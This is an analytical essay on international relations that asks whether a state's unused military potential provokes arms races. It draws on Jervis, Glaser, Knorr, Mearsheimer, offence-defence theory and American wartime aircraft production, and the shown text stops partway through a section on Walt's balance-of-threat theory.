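# Latent military potential and the security dilemma: does unused capacity drive arms races?

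## The security dilemma and the power a state has not used

Latent military potential is the resources, industry, knowledge and technology that a state could turn into military force but has not. Governments watch it in their rivals, sometimes anxiously, and scholars of international relations disagree about whether that anxiety drives arms races. The question arose over steel mills and railways, later over nuclear technology, and now over artificial intelligence, where most of the capacity is civilian.

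Suppose two rivals, A and B, keep armies of the same size and quality, but B has three times A's industry and devotes nearly all of it to civilian goods. Nobody in B's government has proposed attacking anyone. If A does nothing, B could one day turn its factories over to weapons and outbuild A three to one. If A arms, it spends money it would rather spend elsewhere, enters a contest it would probably lose, and gives B a reason to make the switch A feared. Whether A should arm depends mainly on how long B's switch would take and how soon A would see it.

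### Anarchy and the security dilemma

A's difficulty starts with having nobody to appeal to. Scholars call this condition anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to make and enforce laws. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained its effect with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. A group of hunters will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, yet a hunter who doubts his companions will chase the rabbit, and the doubt spreads. States are worse placed than the hunters, because even a government that sincerely wants to leave things as they are cannot bind its successors. This matters a great deal for unused capacity, because an industrial base lasts for decades and the leaders who control it, and their aims, can change within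 months.

In a security dilemma, many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, even if none of them wants to attack. John Herz named the problem in a 1950 article, and the historian Herbert Butterfield discussed it a year later. According to E-International Relations, Herz stressed that the effect does not depend on intentions, since each state sees its own measures as defensive and those of others as possible threats. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), credits Herz with identifying the concept but not with developing it very far. Most later work builds on Jervis.

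Jervis's standard illustration is navies. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, stop other countries' trade and cut off their colonies, whatever the Admiralty intended. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis observes that Grey was half right, because the Germans knew that in any quarrel the Royal Navy could threaten their colonies and trade.

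A less famous example in the same article is closer to the subject here because it concerns a railway rather than a weapon. In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether to extend a line from Quetta to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He reasoned that if Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, and if Russia alone built, Russia would gain a considerable offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and both would have wasted their money, but Britain would be no worse off than before. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that Nicholson never considered the possibility that neither side would. The railway would shorten the time an army needed to arrive, and that was enough to prompt Nicholson's reasoning.

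### Spirals, deterrence and how to tell them apart

The security dilemma can lead to a process that Jervis called the spiral model. State A arms because it feels unsafe. State B knows that it means no harm and assumes that A knows this too, so it concludes from A's weapons that A is aggressive. B arms in turn, and A draws the same conclusion about B. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had any cause to fear the alliance. Anyone who believes this will take a rival's alarm as evidence that the rival is planning aggression.

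Glaser argues that spirals do not require such blindness. If B thinks there is some chance that A already feels secure, then A's build-up is some evidence that A wants more than security, and a perfectly rational B should become more suspicious. He also criticizes the common advice to assume the worst when in doubt. Existing uncertainty about a rival is no reason to think worse of it now, and a policy built on worst cases can easily provoke more than it protects. On this reasoning, B's large industry affects what B could do, but its mere existence should change A's opinion of B's motives very little, because B would want it anyway for civilian purposes.

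The deterrence model instead assumes a rival that wants to expand and that only the strength of others holds back. Restraint encourages such a rival to expand. Jervis gives the example of British policy toward Hitler. British leaders had concluded from the First World War that insecurity breeds conflict, so they mistook an aggressor for a state with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the existing order, but against Hitler it "helped destroy Europe".

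The two models imply opposite policies, and A has to choose between them before it knows B's intentions. Arming against B's factories may lead a frightened or indifferent B to convert them to arms production, but failing to respond to them may tempt a B that is biding its time to act.

### Balancing, and what makes a race

Balancing means offsetting a rival's power. A state can do it internally, by building up its own forces, or externally, by finding allies. In the opening case, internal balancing looks unpromising because A has a third of B's industry. Allies might close the gap, and they would bring factories as well as divisions. John Mearsheimer notes in the chapter *Wealth and Power* that during the Cold War the Soviet Union devoted a larger share of its wealth to defence than the United States did, partly because the Americans had West Germany and Japan on their side while the Soviet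 allies were poor.

Not every increase in a neighbour's arms requires a response, either. After Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed.

In an arms race, each side builds because of the forces that the other has or is expected to have, and would build less if the other did. Two states can buy weapons at the same time without racing, since states also arm because their weapons industries press for orders, because of some third country, or for prestige. Jervis quotes Winston Churchill, as First Lord of the Admiralty, on the small states that were then buying large warships: "It is sport to them. It is death to us." The small states were not building in response to Britain, but Churchill counted their ships because a purchase or a diplomatic deal might add them to an enemy fleet. If Britain had built more ships in response, it would have been arming against a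 rival's forces, but this would not have been a race because only Britain was reacting.

The claim that unused capacity drives arms races has two parts, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that state A arms because of what state B could build. The second is that B responds by converting into arms some capacity it would otherwise have left unused. If a state arms against a rich neighbour that does not respond, it has taken on the expense of arming without starting a race.

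Even a true arms race need not leave everyone worse off than at the start. Jervis's usual explanation is that a state arms, others arm in reply, and the first state's security falls. Glaser notes that this explains why its security falls from the level it reached just after its own build-up, but not why it would fall below where it began. That requires something more, such as each side growing more convinced that the other is greedy.

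### What counts as latent potential

The classic treatment is Klaus Knorr's *War Potential of Nations* (1956), which divides latent strength into economic capacity, the will to fight and administrative skill. In a later encyclopedia article, *Military Power Potential*, Knorr defined a state's potential as the resources it can mobilise for deterrence, defence and war. Some of these resources are already mobilised. The rest were usually called "war potential", and latent military potential means the same thing here.

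Knorr's three components explain why an inventory of factories is a poor guide to military potential. A rich society may be unwilling to give up consumption, leisure or safety for its armed forces, or it may waste what it gives them. Mearsheimer's concept of latent power includes only wealth and population, and in practice he measures it by wealth alone, on the ground that only a populous state can become very rich. His own evidence shows how much wealth leaves unexplained. By 1942 Germany had occupied much of the western Soviet Union and held more than a three-to-one advantage in economic strength over the Soviets, comparable to B's industrial advantage over A in the opening example. Yet the Soviet Union built 24,446 tanks that year, while Germany built 9,200.

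Military power can be divided into three layers. The first is raw resources (people, money, ore, energy, and general scientific skill). The second is capacity that a state can convert directly into military power, such as shipyards, former conscripts in civilian jobs, plants that enrich uranium for power stations and could enrich it further for bombs, or software with both civilian and military uses. The third is fielded forces, which can fight now. Knorr was describing the second layer when he wrote that potential is greater the closer resources already are to the forms that armed forces need, and the more quickly an economy can shift from one product to another.

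Russia before 1914 shows that a country can have a large economy but little surplus to turn into military power. Its national product was similar to Britain's throughout the century after Napoleon, but much of it was food that peasants grew and ate themselves. Russia produced 28,000 machine guns between 1914 and 1917, compared with Germany's 280,000, and in 1915 some Russian soldiers had to wait for a comrade to fall before they got a rifle.

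Hidden forces and organised reserves resemble latent potential, but they already exist. A squadron in a concealed hangar can take off tonight. Better spying could in principle reveal it to a rival, but could not find aircraft that nobody has built. Organised reserves belong with fielded forces, or very near them. The German air force of September 1939 kept a reserve of first-line aircraft equal to 10 to 25 per cent of its front-line strength, according to the American official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Those aircraft had already been built and could be used once ordered into service. A reserve division with officers, weapons and a place to assemble is in the same position, whereas a million men who once did military service are convertible capacity until somebody organises and equips them.

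### How long conversion takes: American aircraft, 1939 to 1944

Conversion time is the time from the decision to convert until usable force exists. Response time is the time a rival needs to notice the conversion and offset it. Both are hard to measure in practice, as the American aircraft programme of the Second World War shows.

The Army Air Forces' statistical tables, *Aircraft and Equipment*, give the official monthly count of military aircraft delivered by factories, starting in January 1940. The figures for 1939 are less reliable. Air & Space Magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives output as 921 warplanes, while the website Weapons and Warfare gives 2,195 aircraft of all types. The official figures from 1940 onward are as follows, with bombers and fighters added together.

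| Year | All military aircraft | Bombers and fighters | Trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 2,883 | 2,731 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 8,540 | 9,376 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 23,414 | 17,632 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 53,367 | 19,942 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 73,903 | 7,578 |

Monthly aircraft output rose more than thirty-fivefold, from 255 in January 1940 to a peak of 9,086 in March 1944.

The conversion took years. On 16 May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes, roughly as many as the country had built since the Wright brothers. William Knudsen, the official in charge of production, estimated that this would take two and a half years, according to the official history's chapter *Production Planning and Organization*. It took slightly less, about twenty-seven months. Total deliveries after the speech, including trainers, passed 50,000 in August 1942. Monthly deliveries peaked nineteen months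 later.

The United States had far less air power ready for combat early in the period than later. In March 1941, ten months after Roosevelt's speech, the combat force of the Army Air Corps had 543 combat aircraft, of which the official historians count 38 as first-line machines fit for battle. Britain had priority for many of the best new planes, and the Air Corps had put off some deliveries to get later models. Production is also only one stage of conversion, because an air force has to train before it can fight. In 1941 the factories delivered more trainers than bombers and fighters together. Shortly before the speech, planners had found that adding just 800 combat planes to the force would require 1,792 more trainers and 394 further combat planes in reserve, for a total of over 3,000 aircraft with other types included.

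The expansion had begun before May 1940. British and French orders had been paying for new American factories since before the war, and according to the chapter *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, they brought the peak of output forward by as much as a year. Floor space in airframe, engine and propeller plants grew from 9.5 million square feet in January 1939 to 13.1 million a year later and 25.5 million in January 1941. Without that head start, Knudsen's estimate might well have been too optimistic.

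Peacetime plans were of limited help. Army procurement offices had surveyed some 20,000 industrial plants and earmarked about half for munitions work in the event of war, but they had no legal right to place orders on that basis, and the plans assumed far too small a need. Officials believed that the aircraft industry could make 15,000 military planes a year with its existing plant, though it had built fewer than 4,000 planes of all kinds in 1938. The official historians think the estimate was probably too high. In the summer of 1940, manufacturers refused the profit terms that Congress had set. Seven weeks after Congress had voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. A foreign analyst could not have predicted this delay from even a complete list of American factories.

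American generals had their own reasons for not converting sooner. George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, argued late in 1940 that the country needed the capacity to equip a wartime force more than it needed the planes, because planes built too early would pile up and become obsolete. Robert Lovett, who later oversaw the Army's air programme, thought productive capacity was a better measure of air power than the number of aircraft at any one moment. If he was right, a prudent state should judge a rival's strength by its factories rather than by counting its aircraft.

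Erwin Rommel, who commanded German forces against the Allies, came to a similar view. Knorr's *The Concept of Economic Potential for War* cites his diary, in which he wrote that once the U-boats had been beaten in the Atlantic, Germany was bound to lose wherever Allied shipping could deliver men and supplies. Knorr adds that not everyone will accept that sheer mass plays so large a role. Rommel's condition about shipping matters because American output became usable force against Germany only after it had crossed an ocean.

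### Who can afford to wait

How A should treat B's unused capacity depends on whether B can convert it faster than A can respond. Suppose A needs one year to notice and offset a conversion. If B needs three years to convert, A can leave B's factories alone until it sees signs of conversion and still respond in time. If B needs only six months, waiting for those signs would leave A exposed for half a year, so A has to arm on suspicion or accept the risk. A need not match B plane for plane, because how much it must build depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to take territory or disarm a rival compared with preventing this.

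Jervis argued, without using these terms, that states able to survive being cheated or surprised have time and a margin for error. They need not match a rival's arms in peacetime, because they can mobilise when war approaches, or even after it begins. He contrasted Britain and Austria after 1815. Britain, protected by the Channel, could wait until an aggressor's aims were clear and then stop him. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would already have been in grave danger by then, so it felt driven to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. The American dispute over the hydrogen bomb was also about whether a state had this margin. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, but its advocates thought that a Soviet lead would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

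Nuclear weapons leave states less time to turn their potential into military strength once a war has started, because the decisive blows might fall within days. Knorr therefore thought that potential a state could mobilise only during a war had lost much of its importance between nuclear powers. He did not think this of potential that a state could turn into weapons in peacetime, during an arms race. He also noticed that the fewer weapons states keep, the more their ability to build new ones matters, which is awkward for disarmament.

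Unused capacity can also be reassuring. A rich state that can arm late has less need to arm early, and its small peacetime army alarms nobody. B's capacity may therefore be part of why its army is no larger than A's. But Jervis warns that a state made secure by superior power can use that safety as a base from which to exploit others.

### Fear of capacity and fear of conversion

State A may fear state B's unused capacity in two ways that are easily confused. It may fear the capacity itself, and arm as B's economy grows, whatever B does with the added wealth. Or it may fear conversion, and arm when B seems likely to turn the capacity into weapons faster than A could respond. If states mostly fear the capacity itself, every rich country provokes others to arm by being rich, and could do little about it short of becoming poorer. If they mostly fear conversion, much depends on how long conversion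 takes, how much warning others would get, and what the rich country is seen to be doing.

Mearsheimer offers mixed evidence that states fear unused capacity itself. He writes that American leaders in the Cold War worried about Soviet economic growth and scientific achievement, including the Sputnik satellite of 1957, and that China later caused similar worry when it had a small military but a huge population and a fast-growing economy. But Sputnik is a doubtful example of fear of capacity alone, since the rocket that launched it was a version of an intercontinental missile. And he says the worry about China was that great wealth would let it readily become a military superpower, which is a fear that it would eventually convert its wealth into military power.

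Nineteenth-century Britain is harder to reconcile with the idea that states fear capacity itself. By Mearsheimer's measure, it had close to 70 per cent of the European great powers' wealth between 1840 and 1860, yet no coalition formed against it. He argues that the Channel made a large army of little use for conquering the continent and unnecessary for defending the island, so Britain did not build one and its neighbours saw no threat to answer. The episode suggests that wealth Britain could not plausibly turn into usable force on land was not enough to unite them, though it does not prove that they were indifferent to that wealth.

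Capacity might also have effects that never show up as weapons. Knorr thought that military power often works silently, when a state gives way rather than find out what a stronger one might do, and he admitted that such effects are hard to trace. If A concedes a disputed border because B could outbuild it, the effect will not appear in military budgets.

In principle, the two fears can be told apart by what a government responds to. A government that fears capacity should arm when its rival's industry expands. One that fears conversion should react to changes in how the rival uses that industry, such as a budget vote, an order for machine tools, or a civilian plant starting to take military contracts. Knorr observed that beginning to mobilise demonstrates intent and can work as a threat, so a fearful neighbour may respond well before the first new weapon appears. The two fears become hard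 to distinguish where conversion is very quick. If B could turn a civilian plant to military use in a fortnight, A would have almost nothing to observe before the new force appeared, and would have to treat the plant itself as the warning.

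## What offence-defence theory says about forces not yet built

Warning helps A only if A can then build enough to hold off whatever B builds, and how much A needs depends on how hard it is to attack. Offence-defence theory is the part of international relations that deals with this. Much of its present form comes from the second half of Jervis's 1978 article, where he examines when one state's gain in security reduces another's.

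### Jervis's two variables and four situations

Jervis thought that the severity of the security dilemma depends mainly on two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, which favours offence when taking territory is easier than holding it. The other is distinguishability, meaning whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also enable it to attack.

The offence-defence balance affects arms races by determining how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. Suppose B adds 30 units of force and A can offset each unit with a third of a unit. A adds 10. If A's 10 worries B, B adds a little over 3, A adds about 1, and the exchange dies out at a combined total of 45 units. If it took five-sixths of a unit to offset each unit, the same first step would lead to a total of 180. If it took more than one unit, every reply would be larger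 than the last, and the race would end only when one side ran out of money or was no longer willing to continue. The balance therefore affects how much unused capacity a single scare can draw into arms production.

The offence-defence balance also affects crises, because it determines whether a state with given forces does better to strike first or to wait. Jervis combined the two variables into four situations.

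| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first | A security dilemma exists, but peaceful states can often all be safe enough |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get warning | Doubly stable |

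According to Jervis, Europe before 1914 came closest to the doubly dangerous situation, mostly because its leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and he thinks that leaders who had understood the technology would have found themselves in the doubly stable situation. He places most of history in the upper right of the table because attacking is usually harder than defending, and because fortresses usually come with armies and mobile guns that can also support an attack.

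Jervis notes that when offence has the advantage, even a large state with faith in its economic strength cannot safely wait to arm, because the war will be over before its factories' products reach the army. A strong offence thus makes potential less useful to its owner if it takes a long time to turn into forces. It also gives rivals more reason to fear any potential that the owner could convert quickly.

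### The balance as a cost ratio

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. At a ratio of three, the attacker must spend three dollars for every dollar the defender has spent. A higher ratio favours the defence.

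Suppose A could field forces worth 100 if it converted everything, and B, with twice the potential, could field 200. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, B would need 300 to defeat a fully mobilised A, which is more than it can build. A would be safe with 67. If the required ratio is only 1.2, B would need 120, while A would need 167 to be safe, which is more than A can build. In general, A can hold out if B's potential divided by A's is smaller than the required ratio.

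This calculation assumes that A converts too, and in time. Suppose each side starts with forces worth 10, and B adds 40 a year once it begins to convert, while A adds 20 a year once it notices. At a ratio of three, B needs 30 to defeat A's original force, which takes six months to reach. If A has started by then, B never becomes strong enough, because each year of A's building raises the force B needs by 60 and B can add only 40. If A starts later, B has a period in which it could defeat A. At a ratio of 1.2, B would be strong enough within seven weeks even if A began on the same day. A favourable ratio therefore lets A build less and start later, but does not remove its need to convert.

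### Why a steel mill fits the theory badly

Both of Jervis's variables describe weapons and how states deploy them, but a steel mill or a data centre is neither offensive nor defensive until somebody decides what to do with it. The mill can supply armour for tanks, reinforcing bars for bunkers or girders for office blocks. The data centre can hold hospital records or run software that picks targets.

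The cost ratio has the same difficulty. Jervis, writing in the 1970s, compared anti-tank missiles at $20,000 each with tanks at half a million dollars, which meant a state could buy 25 missiles for the price of one tank. If B's factories could make either, B's choice between them would help to determine how dangerous its mobilisation was, and A cannot tell from the factories which B will choose. A could assume the worst and prepare for tanks, but Glaser warned against this policy, since it may provoke B into building them.

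Even finished weapons can be hard to classify as offensive or defensive. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga remarked that the answer depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. The British Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that even without a precise line between the two, practical people could see that some cases fell clearly on one side. Most of the delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. Jervis counts a weapon as purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. Forts pass this test, and so does the broad gauge of Russia's railways, which complicated supply for any army crossing the border, including Russia's own. The test doesn't help classify a steel mill, because the mill cannot cross a border but its products can.

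A mainly wants to know whether B's factories are for civilian or military use. Jervis writes that governments find a rival's new transport links more alarming if the links have no commercial value, since nobody would build them except for military reasons. In 1906 the British used similar reasoning to reject a Russian protest about their activities in a district of Persia. They argued that the area mattered to Russia only if Russia wished to attack the Indian frontier or put pressure on Britain. But most latent potential has commercial value. A rival cannot infer a military purpose from a plant that makes money, so the plant would be good cover for a state that did have a military purpose.

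Jervis's argument about warning also needs adjusting. He reasons that if aggressors need distinctive weapons, a peaceful state will have time to respond, because acquiring such weapons almost always takes fairly long and is hard to disguise. But a state with large latent potential already has the factories and trained engineers, so its rivals get less warning.

States have sometimes dealt with a rival's potential by limiting the means of using it. The British statesman Arthur Balfour observed that as long as Afghanistan had few roads and no railways, Russia could not make effective use of its superior numbers at any point vital to the British Empire. Russia likewise sought assurances, when the two powers were dividing Persia into spheres of influence, that Britain would not build threatening railways in the British sphere. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy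 three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. American shipyards remained as productive as before, but an American fleet attacking Japan would have had to cross the ocean without protected bases. These limits were possible because railways and island forts are few, fixed and easy to see.

### Racing from zero

Thomas Schelling considered the extreme case in which no weapons are left to classify as offensive or defensive. In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962), he pointed out that states would still know how to make the weapons they had scrapped, so a crisis could set off a race to rearm. He argued that the stability of such a world would depend on how much a state would gain by rearming first. If a short lead was enough to win, every government would have reason to start at the first rumour that another had started,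 but if those who started late could catch up safely, they could look into the rumour before acting on it. Disarmament would not by itself make it safe to start late, so its designers would have to plan for that.

Suppose two disarmed states can each build a bomb in three months, and one begins in secret. The other notices a month later and begins at once, so its rival has a bomb for one month before it does. If bombs took three years to build, the gap would still be one month, because both states build at the same speed. Between equally fast builders, the delay in noticing therefore matters more than the speed of conversion, although slower work gives inspectors more chances to find it and diplomats more time to stop it. The importance of a one-month lead depends on whether a few bombs could destroy the other side's unfinished programme. Disarmed states might therefore be safer with many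 scattered plants capable of making weapons than with one or two, because scattered plants are harder to destroy, but they would also be harder to inspect.

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, examines how inspection affects whether states can agree to limit a technology that has both civilian and military uses. It applies distinguishability to the difference between those uses rather than between offence and defence, and adds a second variable, integration, which is how deeply a technology is embedded in military organisations and the civilian economy. Inspectors must look closely to catch a violation when distinguishability is low, but if integration is high, close inspection would also expose much unrelated information, including military and commercial secrets. Agreement is hardest when a technology has both low distinguishability and high integration, because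 any inspection thorough enough to be useful would reveal more than the inspected state could accept. Vaynman and Volpe have since extended the argument to AI.

Uranium enrichment shows why integration should be considered separately from distinguishability. A plant that makes reactor fuel looks much like one that could make material for bombs, so distinguishability is low. But a country has only a handful of such plants, and inspectors can visit them without entering unrelated civilian or military sites. Machine tools are spread across thousands of workshops. If A feared that B was secretly using its machine tools to make weapons, inspectors could not visit enough sites to settle the matter.

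### What changes as both sides invest more

The examples so far have treated the ratio as fixed, but it may shift as forces grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study this with contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's investment into its chance of winning. In the simplest one, the attacker's chance is its investment divided by the total, so it stays the same if both sides double their investment. Scale matters only if something else is limited, such as room on a battlefield or flaws in a piece of software. In simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, Garfinkel and Dafoe find that growing investment favours offence when investment is low and defence when it is high.

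When attacker and defender both search more for flaws in software, the attacker benefits at first but later has almost no flaws left to use. Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws, and the two sides are equally good at finding them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that it alone has found. If each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, the attacker can expect 9 usable ones. If each finds 50 per cent, it can expect 25. At 90 per cent the number falls back to 9, and at 99 per cent it is about 1.

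On land, space may be the scarce resource. A border might have ten mountain passes, each with room for only 6,000 attackers at a time, where one defender can hold off three attackers. If each side has 10,000 soldiers, the defender can post 1,000 in each pass, and the attacker can break through by sending 6,000 into one of them. If each side has 25,000, the armies are still equal, but the defender now wins because it can post 2,500 soldiers in each pass, enough to stop 7,500 attackers.

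Even if A would be safe once both had fully mobilised, the early part of a mobilisation could still favour offence. B's best chance would come before A had filled its passes, so an estimate of the forces both could eventually field would not show the danger. Anything that got A through the early stage quickly, such as trained reserves, would help it. The results come from simple models and concern growth on both sides; if only B mobilises, it simply becomes stronger.

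Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), argue that as the balance shifts from defence towards offence, states become worse off at first and then partly recover. In their model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. When defence has a large advantage, modest forces are enough to deter attack, and both states stay at peace while spending little on arms. As offence gains ground, deterrence requires more arms, so in the middle range the states spend heavily on them, and any wars are large. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive.

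The model builds on work by the political scientist James Fearon. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe develop it in three stages, beginning with a single round in which the states' arms levels are given. They also let states care more about the present than the future. This matters for arming because a state pays for weapons now to be safe later.

If the model is right, states should face the most pressure to convert unused capacity into arms when neither offence nor defence has a large advantage, because peace then requires large fielded forces. Where defence is strong, states can leave most of their potential in civilian hands. Where offence is overwhelming, small wars may be over before anyone has converted much. This reading extends the model, which covers arms rather than factories. The right-hand side of the U also depends on quick wars doing little damage. That is plausible when an army seizes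 a province before the other side has mobilised, but much less so when the weapons that favour offence work by destroying cities.

### Can anyone measure the balance?

Critics of offence-defence theory doubt that anybody can measure the balance, and argue that skill and strategy would outweigh it anyway. Jervis's cases give them some support. European leaders misjudged the balance before 1914, and most of them made the opposite mistake before 1940. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, analysts first concluded that cheap missiles had restored the defence's advantage, then began to doubt it. Jervis also quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie's view that a properly concentrated French armoured reserve could have turned the German breakthrough in the Ardennes in 1940 into a German disaster. On that view, the outcome depended on how the two sides used similar tanks.

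The cost ratio is part of Glaser and Kaufmann's reply to the complaints, one of which was that scholars had no agreed definition of what they were trying to measure. They keep skill out of the ratio by asking what each side could achieve if it used its forces well, and treat differences in skill as a separate influence on who wins. They argue that measuring the ratio requires the same kind of analysis that military planners already do when they estimate how a campaign would go.

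That is a fair answer for forces that exist, but a ratio that assumes competent planning shows only how governments ought to behave if they are well informed, and those of 1914 were not. To explain what states actually do, the theory has to use the balance as leaders perceive it, which may be quite different.

The objection is stronger for latent potential, because no planner can simulate a campaign fought with weapons that nobody has designed. Still, A may not need a precise figure. If B has twice A's potential, any ratio above two means that A could defend itself if both sides mobilised fully. An estimate of between 2.5 and 4 would therefore be good enough to act on, while one of between 1.5 and 3 would leave A unsure whether even full mobilisation would make it safe.

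A newer example shows that capacity can affect the balance. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, apply four indicators taken from Glaser and Kaufmann to the use of drones in Taiwan's defence against China. They argue that drones can help Taiwan by wearing down an invading force and complicating its supply, but only under conditions that include affordable procurement and production that can withstand disruption. If Taiwan could not replace the drones it lost, the cost ratio would move against it during the war. A should therefore allow for the possibility that the ratio it uses to judge its own factories and B's depends partly on those factories.

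Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether there is a meaningful offence-defence balance that substantially affects how likely and how severe wars are. He also describes a dispute about whether states can judge one another's intentions. Defensive realists, who think that states mainly seek security, suggest that others might infer what a state wants from the forces it chooses to build. Offensive realists, who think that states seek power because they can never be sure of one another, regard this as a vain hope, since an aggressor has every reason to hide its aims. Latent potential supports the offensive realists' view, because an aggressor that relies on civilian factories has no army to disguise until it starts to build one. But the possibility of hidden aims does not give a state evidence that its rival is an aggressor.

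### When unused capacity should alarm a rival

The theory implies that latent potential is most alarming when converting it into military forces is fast, hard to see, and favours whoever finishes first. Two states that can both convert in a month, and can watch each other doing it, have little to fear if the other starts first. But when finishing first brings an advantage, a state that falls behind temporarily can suffer a permanent loss, such as the capture of a province or the destruction of its unfinished weapons.

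Each condition matters much less without the others. If the side that finishes second can still defend itself, it can tolerate some surprise. If conversion takes years, rivals will probably detect it even in a secretive state. If conversion is quick and decisive but visible, the rival can keep a standing force just large enough to protect itself until it can respond.

These conditions do not include the size of an economy, although it limits what conversion can eventually produce. Suppose A has forces worth 10, needs six months to respond to a threat, and has a ratio of three, so an attacker needs 30 to defeat its present force. One neighbour could eventually field 200, but its first new weapons would take three years to appear, and A would see the work begin. Another could field only 50, but within a month. A should worry first about the second neighbour, because it could field enough to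 win before A could respond.

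## The argument that unused capacity must be balanced against

Many realists would tell A to worry about the larger, slower neighbour as well. Realists think that states under anarchy must provide for their own security, and that the distribution of power explains most of what happens between them. Their case for acting against capacity that a rival has not used rests on four premises:

1. A state can convert its potential into military force.
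2. Other states cannot be sure of its intentions, which may change in any case.
3. It cannot bind its future self to leave the potential unused.
4. Rivals that wait until conversion begins may be too late.

A prudent state therefore offsets a rival's potential now. Besides arming or finding allies, it might expand its own economy or try to slow the rival's growth.

### Waltz, Mearsheimer and Copeland

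Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, ranked states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) by their combined capabilities. He included population, territory, resources and economic strength as well as armed force, so unused potential counts as power in his theory. Stephen Brooks notes in *Dueling Realisms* (1997) that Waltz also listed moves to increase economic capability among the ways a state can balance. On Waltz's account, A could respond to B's factories by building its own.

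Waltz claimed that balances of power tend to form, not that every state will balance. After the Soviet collapse, he argued in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993) that other powers, alone or together, would bring American power into balance. John Mearsheimer objects in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that great powers largely determine international outcomes, so a theory that cannot predict their behaviour can hardly predict the outcomes.

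In Mearsheimer's own theory, offensive realism, great powers take more power whenever the gains exceed the risks. Waltz thought that sensible leaders seek an "appropriate" amount of power and then stop, but Mearsheimer replies that nobody can tell how much is appropriate, or whether what suffices today will suffice later. Great powers have most reason to fear a potential hegemon, which Glenn Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, describes as a state so far ahead of the next strongest, in both its economy and its army, that it has a good chance of dominating its region. A rich state with few soldiers therefore does not meet the definition, though its neighbours may expect it to do so one day.

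Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) focuses on declining states. He distinguishes military power, economic power and what he calls potential power, meaning the population, territory and resources that could support later growth. A state that leads militarily but trails in the other two expects a deep decline that it cannot reverse. Copeland argues that such a state is the most likely to start a major war or to risk one through hard-line policies. His best-known case is Germany's fear of Russia before 1914. In his account, the rival's unused capacity is most dangerous while the rival is still weak, because the declining state can still expect to win. But this argument is about preventive attack and does not show that balancing would work.

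### Does potential get used?

Almost any industrial state can convert some of its potential into military power. The argument also requires that states eventually do so, since state A would be wasting its money by balancing against state B if B never did. Waltz believed that countries' international standing had risen with their material resources "sooner or later, usually sooner".

Some countries have been slow to turn wealth into military power. According to Mearsheimer's *Wealth and Power*, the United States was rich enough to be a great power by 1850 but did not begin building a military to match until 1898. Japan had a larger national product than the Soviet Union by 1987 and still did not build the forces of a great power. Mearsheimer gives strategic reasons for both. The United States needed only a small army to dominate its own hemisphere, while Japan had American troops stationed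 on its territory and Washington limited its rearmament. He also accepts that economic caution can restrain military spending, as it did in Britain in the 1930s, when governments feared that rapid rearmament would wreck the economy, which they called the "fourth arm of defence".

Richard Rosecrance (2002), in *War and Peace*, argues that such explanations leave too much out, because states sometimes fail to use capabilities they clearly possess for reasons that include alignments, democracy, ideology and economic ties. The dispute matters to A because some of these reasons may last longer than others. If only a foreign garrison keeps B from arming, B could start soon after the garrison leaves. If B's voters dislike military spending, a change is likely to take longer and to be visible in elections and budgets.

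A realist can correctly reply that the United States did eventually turn its potential into military power on an enormous scale. But a European government that began arming against that potential in 1850 would have spent money on weapons for nearly half a century before the forces it feared appeared, and most of those weapons would have been obsolete by then.

### What rivals can know about intentions

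Stephen Walt argues in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats rather than power alone. In his view, the threat a state poses depends on its total resources, how near it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions appear. Latent potential falls mainly under total resources, so a rich but distant and apparently peaceful state might provoke no balancing.

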